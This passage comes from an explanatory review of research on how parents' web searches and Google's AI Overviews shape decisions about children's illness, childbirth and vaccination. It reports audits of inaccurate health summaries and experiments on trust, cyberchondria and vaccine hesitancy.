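Some answers were still wrong or misleading. In January, the Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported misleading summaries that the newspaper had shown to experts. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists called this the opposite of standard advice and said it could increase the risk of dying, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Another listed the Pap test, which screens for cervical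 cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) reports that the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, got different answers from different sources when it repeated exactly the same search. A parent who rechecks an answer may therefore find that it has changed.

These examples are about adults, but the Guardian also found summaries of liver tests that ignored the patient's age, and those matter for children as well. A parent trying to read a child's results could not have told whether the numbers applied to the child.

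Google replied that the vast majority of Overviews were factual, that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", and that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. That comparison isn't very reassuring, because Hu and colleagues found that the two gave inconsistent answers on a third of the pages where both appeared.

Google removed its AI summaries on liver tests for only two searches. Typing "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test) still brought one up, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, a reprint of the Guardian's follow-up. Google would not comment on individual removals but said that it made broad improvements where summaries missed context. It left the criticised summaries on cancer and mental health in place because, it said, they linked to reputable sources and told people when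 to seek expert advice.

For the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory tested the claim about expert advice and found no disclaimer where people first see the medical answer. A disclaimer that the AI may be wrong is different from the safeguards that Hu and colleagues counted. An Overview can recommend a doctor without warning that it might be wrong, and many do neither.

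Older children also search for themselves. In July 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media rated Google's AI search features an "unacceptable risk" for children after more than 2,600 searches from child accounts (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*). The problems it reported included inaccurate information and poor handling of searches about mental health crises. Google disputed the report.

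Journalists can show that bad answers exist, but their examples don't show how common they are. There is no register of harm to consult either. Menczer (2026) points out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform and users have no way to report it.

### Later audits

Two audits from 2026 checked whether Overviews match the pages they cite and got very different results. Xu and colleagues split Overviews into 98,020 claims, used a language model to compare each with the cited pages, and found 11% unsupported. Most of the unsupported claims did not appear in the pages, and the rest contradicted a page or relied on pages that disagreed with one another. Only 74 of the 7,583 Overviews they collected came from health searches.

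Agnoli and colleagues looked only at health and got a much worse result. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built from realistic health conversations, and an Overview appeared for 96%. They estimate that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements that carried a citation. Factual claims with no citation made up 21% of all statements. In one case a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. None of the cited pages contained the Overview's instruction to keep the child awake.

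Differences in method probably explain part of the gap between 11% and 43%. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the Overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages attached to the particular statement. The HealthBench questions were also more demanding than trending searches on topics such as the Oscars. They average 44 words, and some run to several messages.

HealthBench also comes with physician-written scoring lists that award points for what a good answer should contain and deduct points for errors. This makes the audit by Agnoli and colleagues the closest thing so far to a measure of the medical quality of Overviews. The Overviews earned 38% of the available points overall, with 54% for accuracy and 22% for completeness. For some questions, physicians had anticipated a particular inaccurate or harmful claim, and 22% of the Overviews for those questions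 made it. That figure covers only those questions, so it isn't the share of all health Overviews that are harmful. Another language model did the marking, though it agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another.

The low score for completeness is partly due to format, because physicians wrote the lists with a chatbot conversation in mind and an Overview is a single summary averaging under 300 words. But a missing warning sign can matter as much to a parent as a false statement. Overviews on high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, were also more likely to cite no source (18%, compared with 6% on low-risk questions).

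The two teams also appear to disagree about source quality, but they compared Overviews with different sets of results. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in Overviews were more credible than those on the rest of the first page, including for health. Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited pages scored lower than the top five results on four of six measures, such as whether a page names its authors. The cited pages also leaned towards commercial publishers like WebMD and Healthline over hospitals and government agencies. Both findings can be right, because the first page includes plenty of weak sites, while Google's top five health results tend to be good. For a parent with a health question, the first few ordinary links may well be a better source than the summary above them.

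Checking an Overview by opening its links may not catch the errors that matter. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how accurate an Overview was and how well its citations supported it. An Overview can state something true that its sources never mention, or accurately repeat a page that is wrong. Overviews also cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% in a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues cite.

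## Does searching change what parents do about illness and birth?

To find out whether online answers change decisions, some researchers have shown people search results or asked them to search, then recorded how their opinions changed. Others have examined search logs, and a group of economists compared births in English neighbourhoods with faster and slower internet.

### When search results contradict the doctor

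Ruth Milanaik, an American paediatrician, and her colleagues asked 1,374 parents to imagine a child who had had a rash and a worsening fever for three days. They recruited the parents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. One group saw screenshots of search results altered to suggest scarlet fever, a bacterial infection that needs antibiotics. Another group saw results suggesting Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that needs different treatment. A control group saw no results. Everyone then read that the doctor had diagnosed scarlet fever, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the diagnosis and how likely they were to seek a second opinion.

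Milanaik presented the results at a conference, and Pediatric Academic Societies' *Internet Health Information Can Reduce Parents’ Trust in Doctors’ Diagnoses* (2017) gives these percentages:

| Search results shown | Trusted the diagnosis | Likely to seek a second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet fever | 90.5% | 21.4% |
| None | 81.0% | 42.0% |
| Kawasaki disease | 61.3% | 64.2% |

Online results that contradicted the doctor lowered trust by about 20 percentage points, while results that agreed with the doctor raised it by about 10. Disagreement isn't necessarily twice as powerful, because trust was already at 81% and had little room to rise. Interest in a second opinion had plenty of room to move in either direction, and the two effects on it were about the same size. *Paging Dr. Google* (2019), the published version of the experiment, reports that all the differences from the control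 group were statistically significant.

The pattern was similar when the search results were milder than the doctor's diagnosis. *The Internet’s Effect on Parental Trust in Pediatrician Diagnosis of Autism* (Pham and Kuznetsova, 2019) described an 18-month-old who did not speak and whose doctor had diagnosed autism. When search results suggested a language delay instead, parents trusted the doctor less and were more likely to want a second opinion. So fear of a worse disease can't be the whole explanation. Parents seem to treat search results as a second opinion, and they lose some confidence in the doctor when the two differ.

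The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Milanaik acknowledged that her scenario was hypothetical and that she hadn't asked parents about their real search habits or their trust in their own paediatrician, according to HealthyWomen's *Parents Turn to Google for Health Advice* (2017). Parents had never met the doctor in the scenario and couldn't ask why other illnesses had been ruled out. Each group also saw results pointing to a single disease, whereas a real search for rash and fever would probably bring up several. Even in the control group, 42% said they would probably want a second opinion about a common childhood infection, which is likely far more than would actually get one.

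### When the parent's doubt is justified

Milanaik worried that parents who doubt a correct diagnosis may delay treatment. Untreated scarlet fever can lead to rheumatic fever and, in some cases, heart damage. But the doctor in the story could have been wrong, because Kawasaki disease also causes fever and a rash. The review *Kawasaki Disease* describes a three-year-old boy who had a week of fever, a rash and an inflamed throat. His doctors diagnosed scarlet fever, but he had Kawasaki disease.

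Missing a case of Kawasaki disease can do lasting harm. According to Jone (2024), in *Update on Diagnosis and Management of Kawasaki Disease*, 25% of untreated children may develop widened or ballooning coronary arteries, the vessels that supply the heart. *Missed or Delayed Diagnosis of Heart Disease by the General Pediatrician* reports that giving antibodies by drip within ten days of the illness starting reduces the share with ballooning arteries (aneurysms) to 4%.

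Doctors diagnose the classic form of Kawasaki disease only after at least five days of fever. They also look for four of five other signs: red eyes without discharge, changes in the lips or mouth, a rash, red or swollen hands and feet, and a swollen gland in the neck. The child in the experiment had had a fever for only three days, so a doctor could not have diagnosed the classic form at that visit. A parent who had read about Kawasaki disease would probably do best to mention it, start the antibiotics, and go back if the fever continued. Parents in the experiment weren't asked whether they would give the antibiotics while waiting for a second opinion, so the results can't show whether their doubts would have delayed treatment.

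Search results can also do harm by supporting a doctor's wrong diagnosis. Parents who had read about scarlet fever were the least likely to want a second opinion, so they would have been the slowest to question the diagnosis if it had been wrong.

Milanaik advised parents to tell the doctor what they have found, and doctors to explain why they chose one diagnosis over another. Jefry Biehler, a paediatrician in Miami who did not work on the study, told HealthDay that doctors should welcome parents' questions. Parents rarely mention their searches, so doctors may have to ask about them.

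### How parents judge their own searches

Milanaik's team chose what parents read, but the 46 Austrian parents in *Online Health Information Seeking for Self and Child* did their own searching. Kubb and Foran randomly assigned them to look up a recent symptom of their own or of their child's. For each parent, the researchers picked the symptom with the highest combined rating for how likely the parent thought it was to return and how much they feared that it would. Parents then had up to 15 minutes to search as they would at home. Those searching for a child took about nine minutes on average and made about three searches.

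Forty of the 46 parents never went past the first page of results, so Google's ranking largely determined what they read. Their first searches for a child were short, but many included the child's age.

Kubb and Foran measured "success" by asking parents whether they were satisfied with the result of their search, so a parent who found a wrong but convincing answer would count as successful. Success was lower among parents who were more anxious about health in general, felt more stressed after the search, or made more searches. The correlations were moderate (between −0.29 and −0.39, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). They don't show whether anxious parents search less well or are just harder to satisfy.

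Parents who rated themselves as good at finding health information online were more satisfied with how the search went. But their ratings were not clearly related to how successful they were, how long they spent or how many searches they made. One possible reason is that people who search badly may not know it.

Searching did not make these parents measurably more stressed. The average stress score rose from 27.3 to 28.0 in the child group and fell from 24.4 to 23.6 in the other group, but neither change was statistically significant. Parents searching for a child were somewhat more inclined to discuss what they had found with a doctor, scoring 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.8 in the other group. With only 23 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

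Parents in this laboratory study seemed calmer than those in Kubb and Foran's review, but many parents in the review had a child who was already a patient. Parents in the laboratory were often looking up a cough that had already gone, and the researchers had excluded families with chronic illness. A study this small could also miss a modest rise in stress.

### Judging how urgent an illness is

Parents can be satisfied with a search and still be wrong. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) tested how accurately 5,000 American adults, not all of them parents, judged medical cases. Each person read one of 48 short cases and imagined it happening to a close family member. They named three possible diagnoses and chose one of four levels of urgency, from letting the problem get better on its own to calling 911 or going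 to an emergency department. They then searched the web, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

The share who named the correct diagnosis rose from 49.8% to 54.0%. The share who judged the urgency correctly barely changed, from 74.5% to 74.1%. Average anxiety and confidence did not change. Twenty-one primary care doctors who read the same cases without the internet got the diagnosis right 96% of the time and the urgency right 91% of the time.

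After searching, about 85% of people kept their first diagnosis and 87% kept their first judgment of urgency. Levine and Mehrotra suggest that people may search for support for what they already think. Among all participants, 9.6% changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one and 5.4% did the reverse. For urgency, 6.2% corrected a mistake and 6.6% made a new one, so accuracy barely changed. The urgency result matters more for parents, because a parent can decide whether to leave for the hospital without knowing what the illness is.

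The researchers also scored urgency leniently. For the main results, they merged the four levels into two, so a person who would see a doctor later the same day about a heart attack counted as correct. Even so, before searching, people misjudged 13% of the emergencies, meaning they would have waited up to a week or not seen a doctor at all. Searching made no significant difference to this rate.

Levine and Mehrotra had no control group that reconsidered the cases without searching, so some of the small gain in diagnosis may have come from a second try. Each case was also under 50 words and already contained the relevant facts, whereas a parent would first have to notice them in the child. Researchers have since used written cases to test whether chatbots help people more than searching did.

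### When a search makes a symptom seem worse

An average can stay the same even when some people become frightened and others calm down. In *Cyberchondria*, White and Horvitz studied how searches about ordinary symptoms turn into searches about serious diseases. They define cyberchondria as an unfounded escalation of concern about common symptoms, based on what people find on the web. Both worked at Microsoft, which ran its own search engine.

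They first counted how often web pages linked headaches to tension, caffeine withdrawal and brain tumours. Brain tumours made up 26% of these mentions in a search engine's top ten results for "headache", compared with 3% in a large random sample of web pages and none in a search of a specialist health site. About one American in 10,000 develops a brain tumour in a given year.

White and Horvitz then examined 11 months of browsing records from people who had agreed to share them. Of these people, 8,732 had searched for at least one of 12 symptoms, including fever and rash. Using software, the researchers found that 5.3% of the search sessions moved on to a serious illness or a more alarming version of the symptom, and 7.4% to a common, harmless explanation.

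These percentages are too low because the software could recognise only the diseases on its list for each symptom. The researchers read 250 of the sessions it had marked as unchanged and found many that it had missed. Adjusting for these raises the figures to about a third of sessions for serious illnesses and about a quarter for harmless explanations. But the adjusted figures overstate the problem, because they include sessions in which the person typed the disease before the symptom or in the same search.

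Sessions that escalated averaged 29 pages viewed, compared with 16 in those that moved to a harmless explanation. They also included a larger share of medical pages from government, university and non-profit sites. Reading reliable sources therefore doesn't seem to prevent escalation, perhaps because a careful page about headaches will mention brain tumours. People who were already frightened may also have read more and chosen their sources more carefully.

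The browsing records can't show how anyone felt, and some of these people may just have been curious or may already have had a diagnosis. White and Horvitz surveyed 515 Microsoft employees who searched for health information. About half said they at least occasionally took the order of search results as a guide to which illness was most likely, although search engines don't rank pages by how likely an illness is. White and Horvitz also suspected that worried people's clicks could push pages about rare, frightening diseases higher in the results.

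Of the employees surveyed, 24% believed that something they read online had led them to make an appointment they would not otherwise have made. Of these, 73% said the appointment had reassured them that their worries were not justified. The remaining 27% may include some people who had a real problem and others who did not feel reassured.

These answers came from adults who were often searching about themselves, and the trade-off is different for a young child. Three unnecessary visits for every useful one could be well worth it if the useful one catches a serious infection. Most young babies with a fever don't have a dangerous infection, but few doctors would say their parents were wrong to seek care.

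### Broadband and caesareans in England

The strongest evidence that going online changes medical care comes from hospital records of about half a million births. *Mums Go Online* (Amaral-Garcia, Nardotto and colleagues, 2020) examined whether better internet access changed how women in England gave birth between 2000 and 2011. Simply comparing women with and without the internet would have been misleading, because people with higher incomes and more education tended to get it sooner, and women from better-off areas were also more likely to have a caesarean.

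The researchers got around this problem by using differences in how far homes were from their telephone exchange. Most broadband in England then ran over copper telephone lines from a local exchange, and the signal weakened with distance. In the middle of the decade, a home more than two kilometres from its exchange often had a connection good enough for little more than email, and households further away were less likely to pay for broadband. Engineers had laid out the network in the 1930s for voice calls, and the areas served by each exchange had irregular shapes. Two neighbouring areas could therefore belong to different exchanges, with one area close to its exchange and the other far from its own.

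Amaral-Garcia and colleagues found 1,209 pairs of adjacent areas like this, with about 600 households in each area. On average, the closer area was 1.7 kilometres from its exchange and the farther one 3.2 kilometres. The mothers on each side were similar in age and health, and 97.5% of them gave birth in the same set of hospitals, so differences between hospitals can't explain much. In 2000, when almost nobody had broadband, the caesarean rate was 20.9% in the closer areas and 21.1% in the farther ones.

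Broadband spread quickly from 2005, and the two rates then moved apart. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences to measure how much more the caesarean rate rose in the closer areas than in the farther ones. This removes any fixed difference between neighbours and any national trend that affects both. The rate rose by an extra 0.52 percentage points in the closer areas, which is 2.5% of the rate in 2000, or about one more caesarean for every 190 births. The effect of having broadband is probably larger, because some homes in the farther areas had it and some in the closer areas did not.

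Among first-time mothers, the extra rise was 1.36 points, or 6%. The abstract describes this as a rise in elective (planned) caesareans, but the detailed results show that it covers all caesareans in this group. Excluding emergency operations, the increase was 0.52 points for first-time mothers, which was only weakly significant, and 0.47 points for mothers who had given birth before. Emergency caesareans did not rise significantly among mothers overall, but there is no separate figure for first-time mothers. The evidence that better internet led to more caesareans is therefore stronger than the evidence that first-time mothers asked for more planned ones.

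A separate calculation that used estimated connection speeds instead of distance gave a similar result for first-time mothers. The increase for all mothers was no longer statistically significant, but using estimated speeds makes a real effect harder to detect.

The effect was concentrated in lower-income areas, where the caesarean rate among first-time mothers rose by an extra 2.23 points. The increase in higher-income areas was small and not statistically significant. Women in higher-income areas had started with a higher rate, and by 2011 the gap had almost closed.

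### What the mothers may have read

Hospital records don't show whether these women read about childbirth online, or which pages they read. Amaral-Garcia and colleagues cite a 2010 national survey in which 49% of first-time mothers had used pregnancy websites and blogs outside the National Health Service (NHS) and 16% had used the NHS website. The shares were lower among mothers who had given birth before (39% and 8%), which fits the larger effect among first-time mothers.

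The researchers suggest that women read other mothers' accounts of difficult natural births, or saw that celebrities had chosen caesareans. They also think that women in poorer areas may have learned that they could ask for the operation, as better-off women already did. These explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them. Some women may have read accurate information and chosen a caesarean for good reasons. Broadband could also have affected births even if no one read about birth online. Other studies the researchers cite link broadband to body weight and to how many children women have, although the analysis adjusts for the mother's age, previous pregnancies and recorded health problems.

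It is therefore hard to say whether the extra caesareans were a mistake. They cost the NHS an estimated £6.5 million a year, and the researchers found no medical benefit. But the researchers did not measure how women felt about the birth, and avoiding labour may have mattered a great deal to a woman who was terrified of it.

### Effects on children's health

Amaral-Garcia and colleagues found no significant change in any of the newborn outcomes they examined: premature birth, low birth weight, signs of distress, stillbirth, resuscitation, and whether the baby went home, stayed in hospital or died. Mothers' outcomes, such as injuries during vaginal birth, did not change significantly either.

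This is less reassuring than it seems. If better internet changed the delivery of one baby in 190, even a large effect on that baby would barely change the average for all 190. Stillbirth and some of the other outcomes are also rare, so their estimates are imprecise. The outcomes cover only the birth and the hospital stay, so they would miss problems that appeared later.

There is even less evidence on childhood illness. Search results can change how much parents trust a diagnosis, and going online seems to change the treatment some mothers receive. But none of these researchers followed sick children whose parents had doubted the doctor, so nobody knows how often a second opinion caught a missed illness, such as Kawasaki disease, and how often it only delayed treatment, such as antibiotics.

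## Does searching change what parents decide about vaccines?

Vaccination is easier to study than a disputed diagnosis, because health services record which children have had which vaccines. Researchers mostly worry about vaccine hesitancy, which means delaying, refusing or being unsure about a recommended vaccine that is available.

Suppose a survey finds that parents who read a lot about vaccines online are less likely to vaccinate. The reading may have discouraged them, which researchers call influence. Or these parents may already have been wary and looked for pages that supported their view, which is selection. If selection explains the whole pattern, better search results would change very few decisions.

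Any link between searching and vaccine decisions is probably due in part to doubts parents had before they searched. *Opportunities and challenges of Web 2.0 for vaccination decisions* (Betsch, Brewer and colleagues, 2012) reports that parents who already think vaccines are risky are more inclined to look for other parents' stories online. *Parental Online Information Access and Childhood Vaccination Decisions in North America* (2020), a review of 34 articles, found that parents who trust their doctor or nurse tend to rely on them for vaccine information, while parents who lack that trust often go online. The review also found that parents' search terms strongly affected how many vaccine myths they came across. A parent who types "vaccine dangers" is therefore likely to see more myths than one who types "vaccine schedule", and was probably more worried to begin with.

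### Ten minutes with an altered Google

Researchers can get around this problem by controlling what a search engine returns and randomly assigning people to different versions of it. *The Impact of Search Engine Selection and Sorting Criteria on Vaccination Beliefs* (Allam, Schulz and Nakamoto, 2014) reports two such experiments.

The research began with 39 American marketing students studying in Switzerland. The students answered 14 true-or-false questions about vaccines and 15 questions about their attitudes. They then spent ten minutes looking up vaccination, using any search terms they liked, and answered the same questions again.

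Twelve students used ordinary Google. Fourteen used a version that searched only reliable sites, such as those of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which has since changed its vaccine page. The other 13 used a version that searched only 88 sites opposed to vaccination. Both altered versions looked like ordinary Google, and the students didn't know that the researchers had changed them.

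Knowledge rose significantly only among the students who saw reliable sites. They also came to see flu vaccination for adults as more important and the swine flu vaccine as more effective. The students who saw anti-vaccine sites became more worried about side effects in adults and more inclined to believe that vaccines do more harm than good. Attitudes didn't change significantly in the group that used ordinary Google.

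These four shifts in attitude came from 45 comparisons (15 questions in each of three groups), and chance alone would produce about two shifts at the usual significance threshold. All four went in the direction the researchers had predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the experiment was too small to be more than a pilot.

For the larger experiment, the researchers recruited 197 people through Mechanical Turk. One group again used ordinary Google. The other five groups saw pages of ten results, with none, four, six, eight or all ten against vaccination. When the results were mixed, the anti-vaccine pages came first. These participants answered questions only after searching.

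Participants who saw a larger share of anti-vaccine pages knew less about vaccines, feared side effects more and saw less benefit in vaccination. All three trends were statistically significant. However, most of the difference in fear was between people who saw only reliable pages and everyone else. People who saw four anti-vaccine results out of ten feared side effects about as much as those who saw ten out of ten.

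The ordinary Google group was also more fearful than the reliable-only group, and no less fearful than the groups that saw anti-vaccine pages. Allam and colleagues concluded that normal Google created as much fear as their altered versions, but that may be too strong. The larger experiment had no questionnaire beforehand, so it can't show whether Google made people more afraid or the reliable pages made them less afraid. In the student experiment, attitudes changed little after students used ordinary Google.

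The researchers assigned the search engines at random, so people's choice of search engine can't explain the differences between groups. But both samples were small, with 12 to 45 people per group, and neither consisted of parents deciding about a child. The researchers measured beliefs within minutes of the search, so the effects may have faded by the following week. The results also date from 2012, when Google ranked pages differently.

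### Did people notice the bad pages?

In the student experiment, the three groups rated their information as similarly trustworthy, relevant and persuasive. Allam and colleagues concluded that people searching for health information online are "flying blind". But with 39 students, the experiment could have detected only a large difference, and the differences in relevance and in trust in Google were close to significant (p = 0.06 for both).

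The results were more mixed in the larger experiment, where people could like or dislike each page in their search results. Likes made up 83% of the ratings for reliable pages and 65% of those for anti-vaccine pages, so people noticed some difference but still liked most of the anti-vaccine pages they rated. They also rated their information lower overall when more of it came from anti-vaccine sites.

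People's ratings of the information had almost no correlation with their views on vaccines after the search, so readers who thought a page was poor could still have picked up fears from it.

Participants who had a choice also opened anti-vaccine pages more often than their share of the results would predict. When these pages made up 40% of the results, they were 52% of the pages people opened, and when they made up 60%, they were 71%. Allam and colleagues suggested that the anti-vaccine pages looked more interesting. A simpler explanation is that these pages were always at the top of the list, where people click most.

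### Short visits and personal stories

A large internet experiment published in 2010 tested what happens when people visit anti-vaccine sites directly. Participants looked at a vaccine-critical website, a neutral one or both, and were asked to look for either the risks of vaccinating or the risks of not vaccinating. Five to ten minutes on the vaccine-critical site made vaccination seem riskier and skipping it seem less risky, and lowered people's intention to vaccinate. People who reacted more emotionally to the site changed their view of the risk more.

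The emotional effect fits Betsch and colleagues' argument about personal stories, which most vaccine-critical websites use. A mother's account of her child falling ill after an injection is concrete, easy to follow and upsetting. In laboratory experiments they cite, people who read more stories of harm judged the risk higher, regardless of the accompanying statistics.

People estimate how common something is from how often they come across it. Someone who reads two good stories and two bad ones may assume that both outcomes are equally likely. Bad stories about vaccines are far more common online than good ones, partly because parents can see a child cry or run a fever after an injection but can't know whether the child would have caught measles without it.

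This lets selection and influence reinforce each other. A worried parent looks for other parents' experiences, finds mostly bad ones, and becomes more worried.

### Searching to check a false claim

Many guides to spotting misinformation advise people to search online for a claim before believing it. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments with American adults, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They chose popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and asked professional fact-checkers to judge them. Participants judged the same articles, with or without searching online.

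In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles. In the first, encouraging people to search raised the share who rated such an article as true by 5.7 percentage points, or about a fifth. In another, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called the article false or misleading switched to calling it true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched the other way.

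The researchers expected better results once fact-checkers had time to respond, but the effect was about the same three to six months later (6.6 points). It was also similar for articles about COVID-19 (6.7 points), a subject that reliable outlets were covering heavily at the time.

In the last experiment, one group had to search with Google while a browser extension recorded their search results. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. Among people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one.

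Aslett and colleagues think many of these people ran into "data voids", which are topics or phrases that hardly any reliable site has written about. False stories often use unusual wording that reliable publishers don't repeat, so searching Google for those words mostly returns pages that repeat the story. Several pages with the same claim can look like independent confirmation.

One of the false articles claimed that COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates were leading to an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site. None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Across all the false articles, 77% of searches that used the headline or web address returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Some of those results were the original article, but the gap was still wide when it was excluded (57%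 and 18%).

A parent who copies an alarming sentence about a vaccine from a social media post into Google could run into the same problem. Health agencies cover vaccines thoroughly, which should leave fewer voids, but a new rumour or an unusual phrase could still lead to one.

Searching raised belief in false articles only among people whose results included a fair number of unreliable sites. People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched. The selection problem could affect this comparison, because the researchers assigned people to search but didn't assign their results. Aslett and colleagues acknowledge that people who saw poor results had typed different words and may have differed in other ways.

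*Query Smarter, Trust Better* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 765 of the searches about false articles. People who judged the article correctly made slightly more searches (1.8 on average, compared with 1.5), got results from better sources and reused fewer words from the headline. They may have searched well because they already doubted the story, so the data can't show that copying their habits would help. The researchers had little success when they tried to teach people better search habits through the design of the search page.

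Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 15 points in the last experiment. Overall, searching seems to have made people more willing to believe whatever they were checking. That helps a parent checking accurate advice from a nurse but harms one checking a rumour. Among the COVID-19 articles, however, searching raised belief in the false ones and had no significant effect on belief in the true ones.

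Some evidence also favours checking. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet. Their average credibility rating for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had found the videos fairly unconvincing to start with, and may have searched for reasons to dismiss them. A video's speaker may also be easier to look up than a claim in a news article.

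### Do people choose pages that suit them?

The experiments on search results are good at showing how results influence people, but they take away the choice hesitant parents normally have about what to read. To study that choice, researchers have to let people search freely and track what they read.

*Searching online for information about vaccination* (2019) tracked the eye movements of 56 German undergraduates as they browsed. The students read a balanced and varied set of pages, showed no preference for those that matched their attitudes, and did not change their attitudes afterward. This is evidence against both selective reading and an effect of reading on attitudes, but 56 students are too few to rule out modest effects. Undergraduates with no child to vaccinate also have less reason to defend an opinion than a parent who has already refused a vaccine.

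Aslett and colleagues found that people whose politics matched the slant of a false article were slightly more likely to get unreliable search results, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. There was clearer evidence that people with lower digital literacy, or skill in using the internet, were more likely to search by pasting in the article's headline or web address. Some of what looks like a preference for anti-vaccine pages could therefore be the result of poor searching.

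Other work suggests that people are unusually selective about vaccine information. *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* (2025) reviews evidence that people favour health information that fits their existing anxieties, and that this tendency may be stronger among vaccine sceptics and people who are sure of their own judgment. Health literacy doesn't necessarily help. *Parental Health Literacy as a Determinant of Parenting Practices* (2026) describes an Israeli study in which parents with higher health literacy were less willing to vaccinate, as were those who put more trust in informal sources. In another study, however, Indian mothers with higher health literacy were more likely to have their children complete the three doses of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine. Skilled readers may be better at finding both good information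 and support for what they already believe.

Parents can get biased search results without deliberately choosing a bad page. Allam and colleagues collected their 88 anti-vaccine sites by typing phrases such as "dangerous vaccines" and "vaccination and autism" into ordinary search engines. A parent who typed the same words at the time would have found many of the same sites, and frightened parents are the most likely to use such words.

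Both explanations are therefore probably partly right. The randomised experiments show that the results a search engine returns can change a person's beliefs, an effect that selection alone can't explain. But they can't show how much of the difference between hesitant and confident parents comes from searching.

### A court ruling in Italy

A change in parents' beliefs also may not change whether they vaccinate their children. *Vaccine hesitancy and (fake) news* (Carrieri, Madio and Principe, 2019) looked for an effect on uptake, the share of children who get vaccinated.

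In March 2012 a court in Rimini awarded compensation to a family after accepting that the MMR vaccine had caused their child's autism. Research has found no such link. Newspapers across Italy reported the ruling, and Google searches there for "vaccini autismo" (vaccines autism) rose by 600% compared with the years before.

Italians everywhere could read about the ruling in a newspaper, but they didn't all have the same access to what followed online. Broadband coverage rose from 15% in 2006 to 76% in 2016, faster in some regions than in others. Much of the difference came from old telephone lines in poor condition and from hills and mountains, which made upgrades harder. Hesitant parents had no control over either, so selection is a less likely explanation than it would be in a survey of people who chose to read about vaccines.

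The researchers compared vaccination records for 21 areas from 2006 to 2016 to test whether uptake fell more after the ruling in areas with more broadband. They used difference-in-differences, the method Amaral-Garcia and colleagues used to study caesareans in England. The table shows how much lower uptake was after the ruling for every extra 10 percentage points of broadband coverage.

| Vaccine | Fall in uptake by age two |
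|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | 1.55 points |
| Measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) | 1.44 points |
| Polio | 1.23 points |
| Diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus | 1.14 points |
| *Haemophilus influenzae* type b | 0.73 points (not significant) |

In a region where 10,000 children turn two each year, a fall of 1.44 percentage points means about 144 more children without the MMR vaccine. That is a small change in average uptake, but measles spreads so easily that about 95% of people need to be immune to prevent outbreaks. Carrieri and colleagues report that the fall took uptake below that level.

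To test the result, they allowed each region its own trend, which raised the MMR estimate to 1.93 points. They also ran the analysis 2,000 times with randomly chosen years and coverage figures. The average effect was close to zero, as it should be if the method doesn't produce false effects.

The result still calls for caution because the coverage figures count households that could have had broadband, whether or not they paid for it. Nobody recorded what parents read, so the "fake news" in the title is an assumption about what the extra internet access brought them. The study is also much coarser than the English one, with 21 areas and about 215 yearly observations.

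Another weakness is that the statistical model allows for a steady national trend and a single shift after the ruling, but not for separate ups and downs in each year. Broadband was spreading across the country while vaccination was falling, so some of the estimated effect could come from a national decline that had nothing to do with the internet. However, the study's graphs show that vaccination fell more steeply in regions with more broadband coverage, which a national decline alone wouldn't explain.

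It is also odd that a ruling about MMR was followed by an equally large fall in hepatitis B vaccination. The fear may have spread from one vaccine to the others. Carrieri and colleagues cite Chang (2018), which found such spillover in the United States after the earlier scare over MMR and autism. But a similar fall for every vaccine could also mean that something else was reducing vaccination in regions with better broadband.

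Vaccine scares can reduce uptake without much influence from the internet. According to research that Carrieri and colleagues cite, MMR uptake in the United Kingdom fell by more than five percentage points in the five years after the original claim linking the vaccine to autism, then recovered. Few British homes had broadband for much of that time. The Italian estimate leaves out any effect that newspapers and television had equally across the country, so the total effect of the ruling may have been larger.

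This is the only study of searching and vaccines described so far that measured uptake. It suggests that better internet access can lower vaccination by one or two percentage points after a scare, but it provides little evidence about ordinary years, when no court ruling is in the news. The search experiments all measured beliefs or intentions, a limitation that also affects trials of vaccine chatbots.

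### Thirteen Turkish parents in the United States

Parents rarely rely on search alone. *Ethical analysis of childhood vaccination information processes among Turkish parents* (Çelik, Topçu and colleagues, 2026) reports January 2026 interviews about routine childhood vaccines with 13 Muslim parents born in Türkiye and living in five American states. Many wanted to know whether a vaccine was halal, meaning permissible in Islam, because some vaccines contain ingredients from pigs, but their doctors often couldn't tell them.

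So the parents looked for information elsewhere. One mother read the ingredient lists that the US Food and Drug Administration publishes for each brand, and a father used the CDC's vaccination schedule. Others listened to podcasts or read a Turkish professor's website. One father knew that a brand contained pork when his doctor said it didn't. He asked the doctor to check, and the packaging showed that he was right. Online research can help a parent correct a professional, as it could for one who had read about Kawasaki disease.

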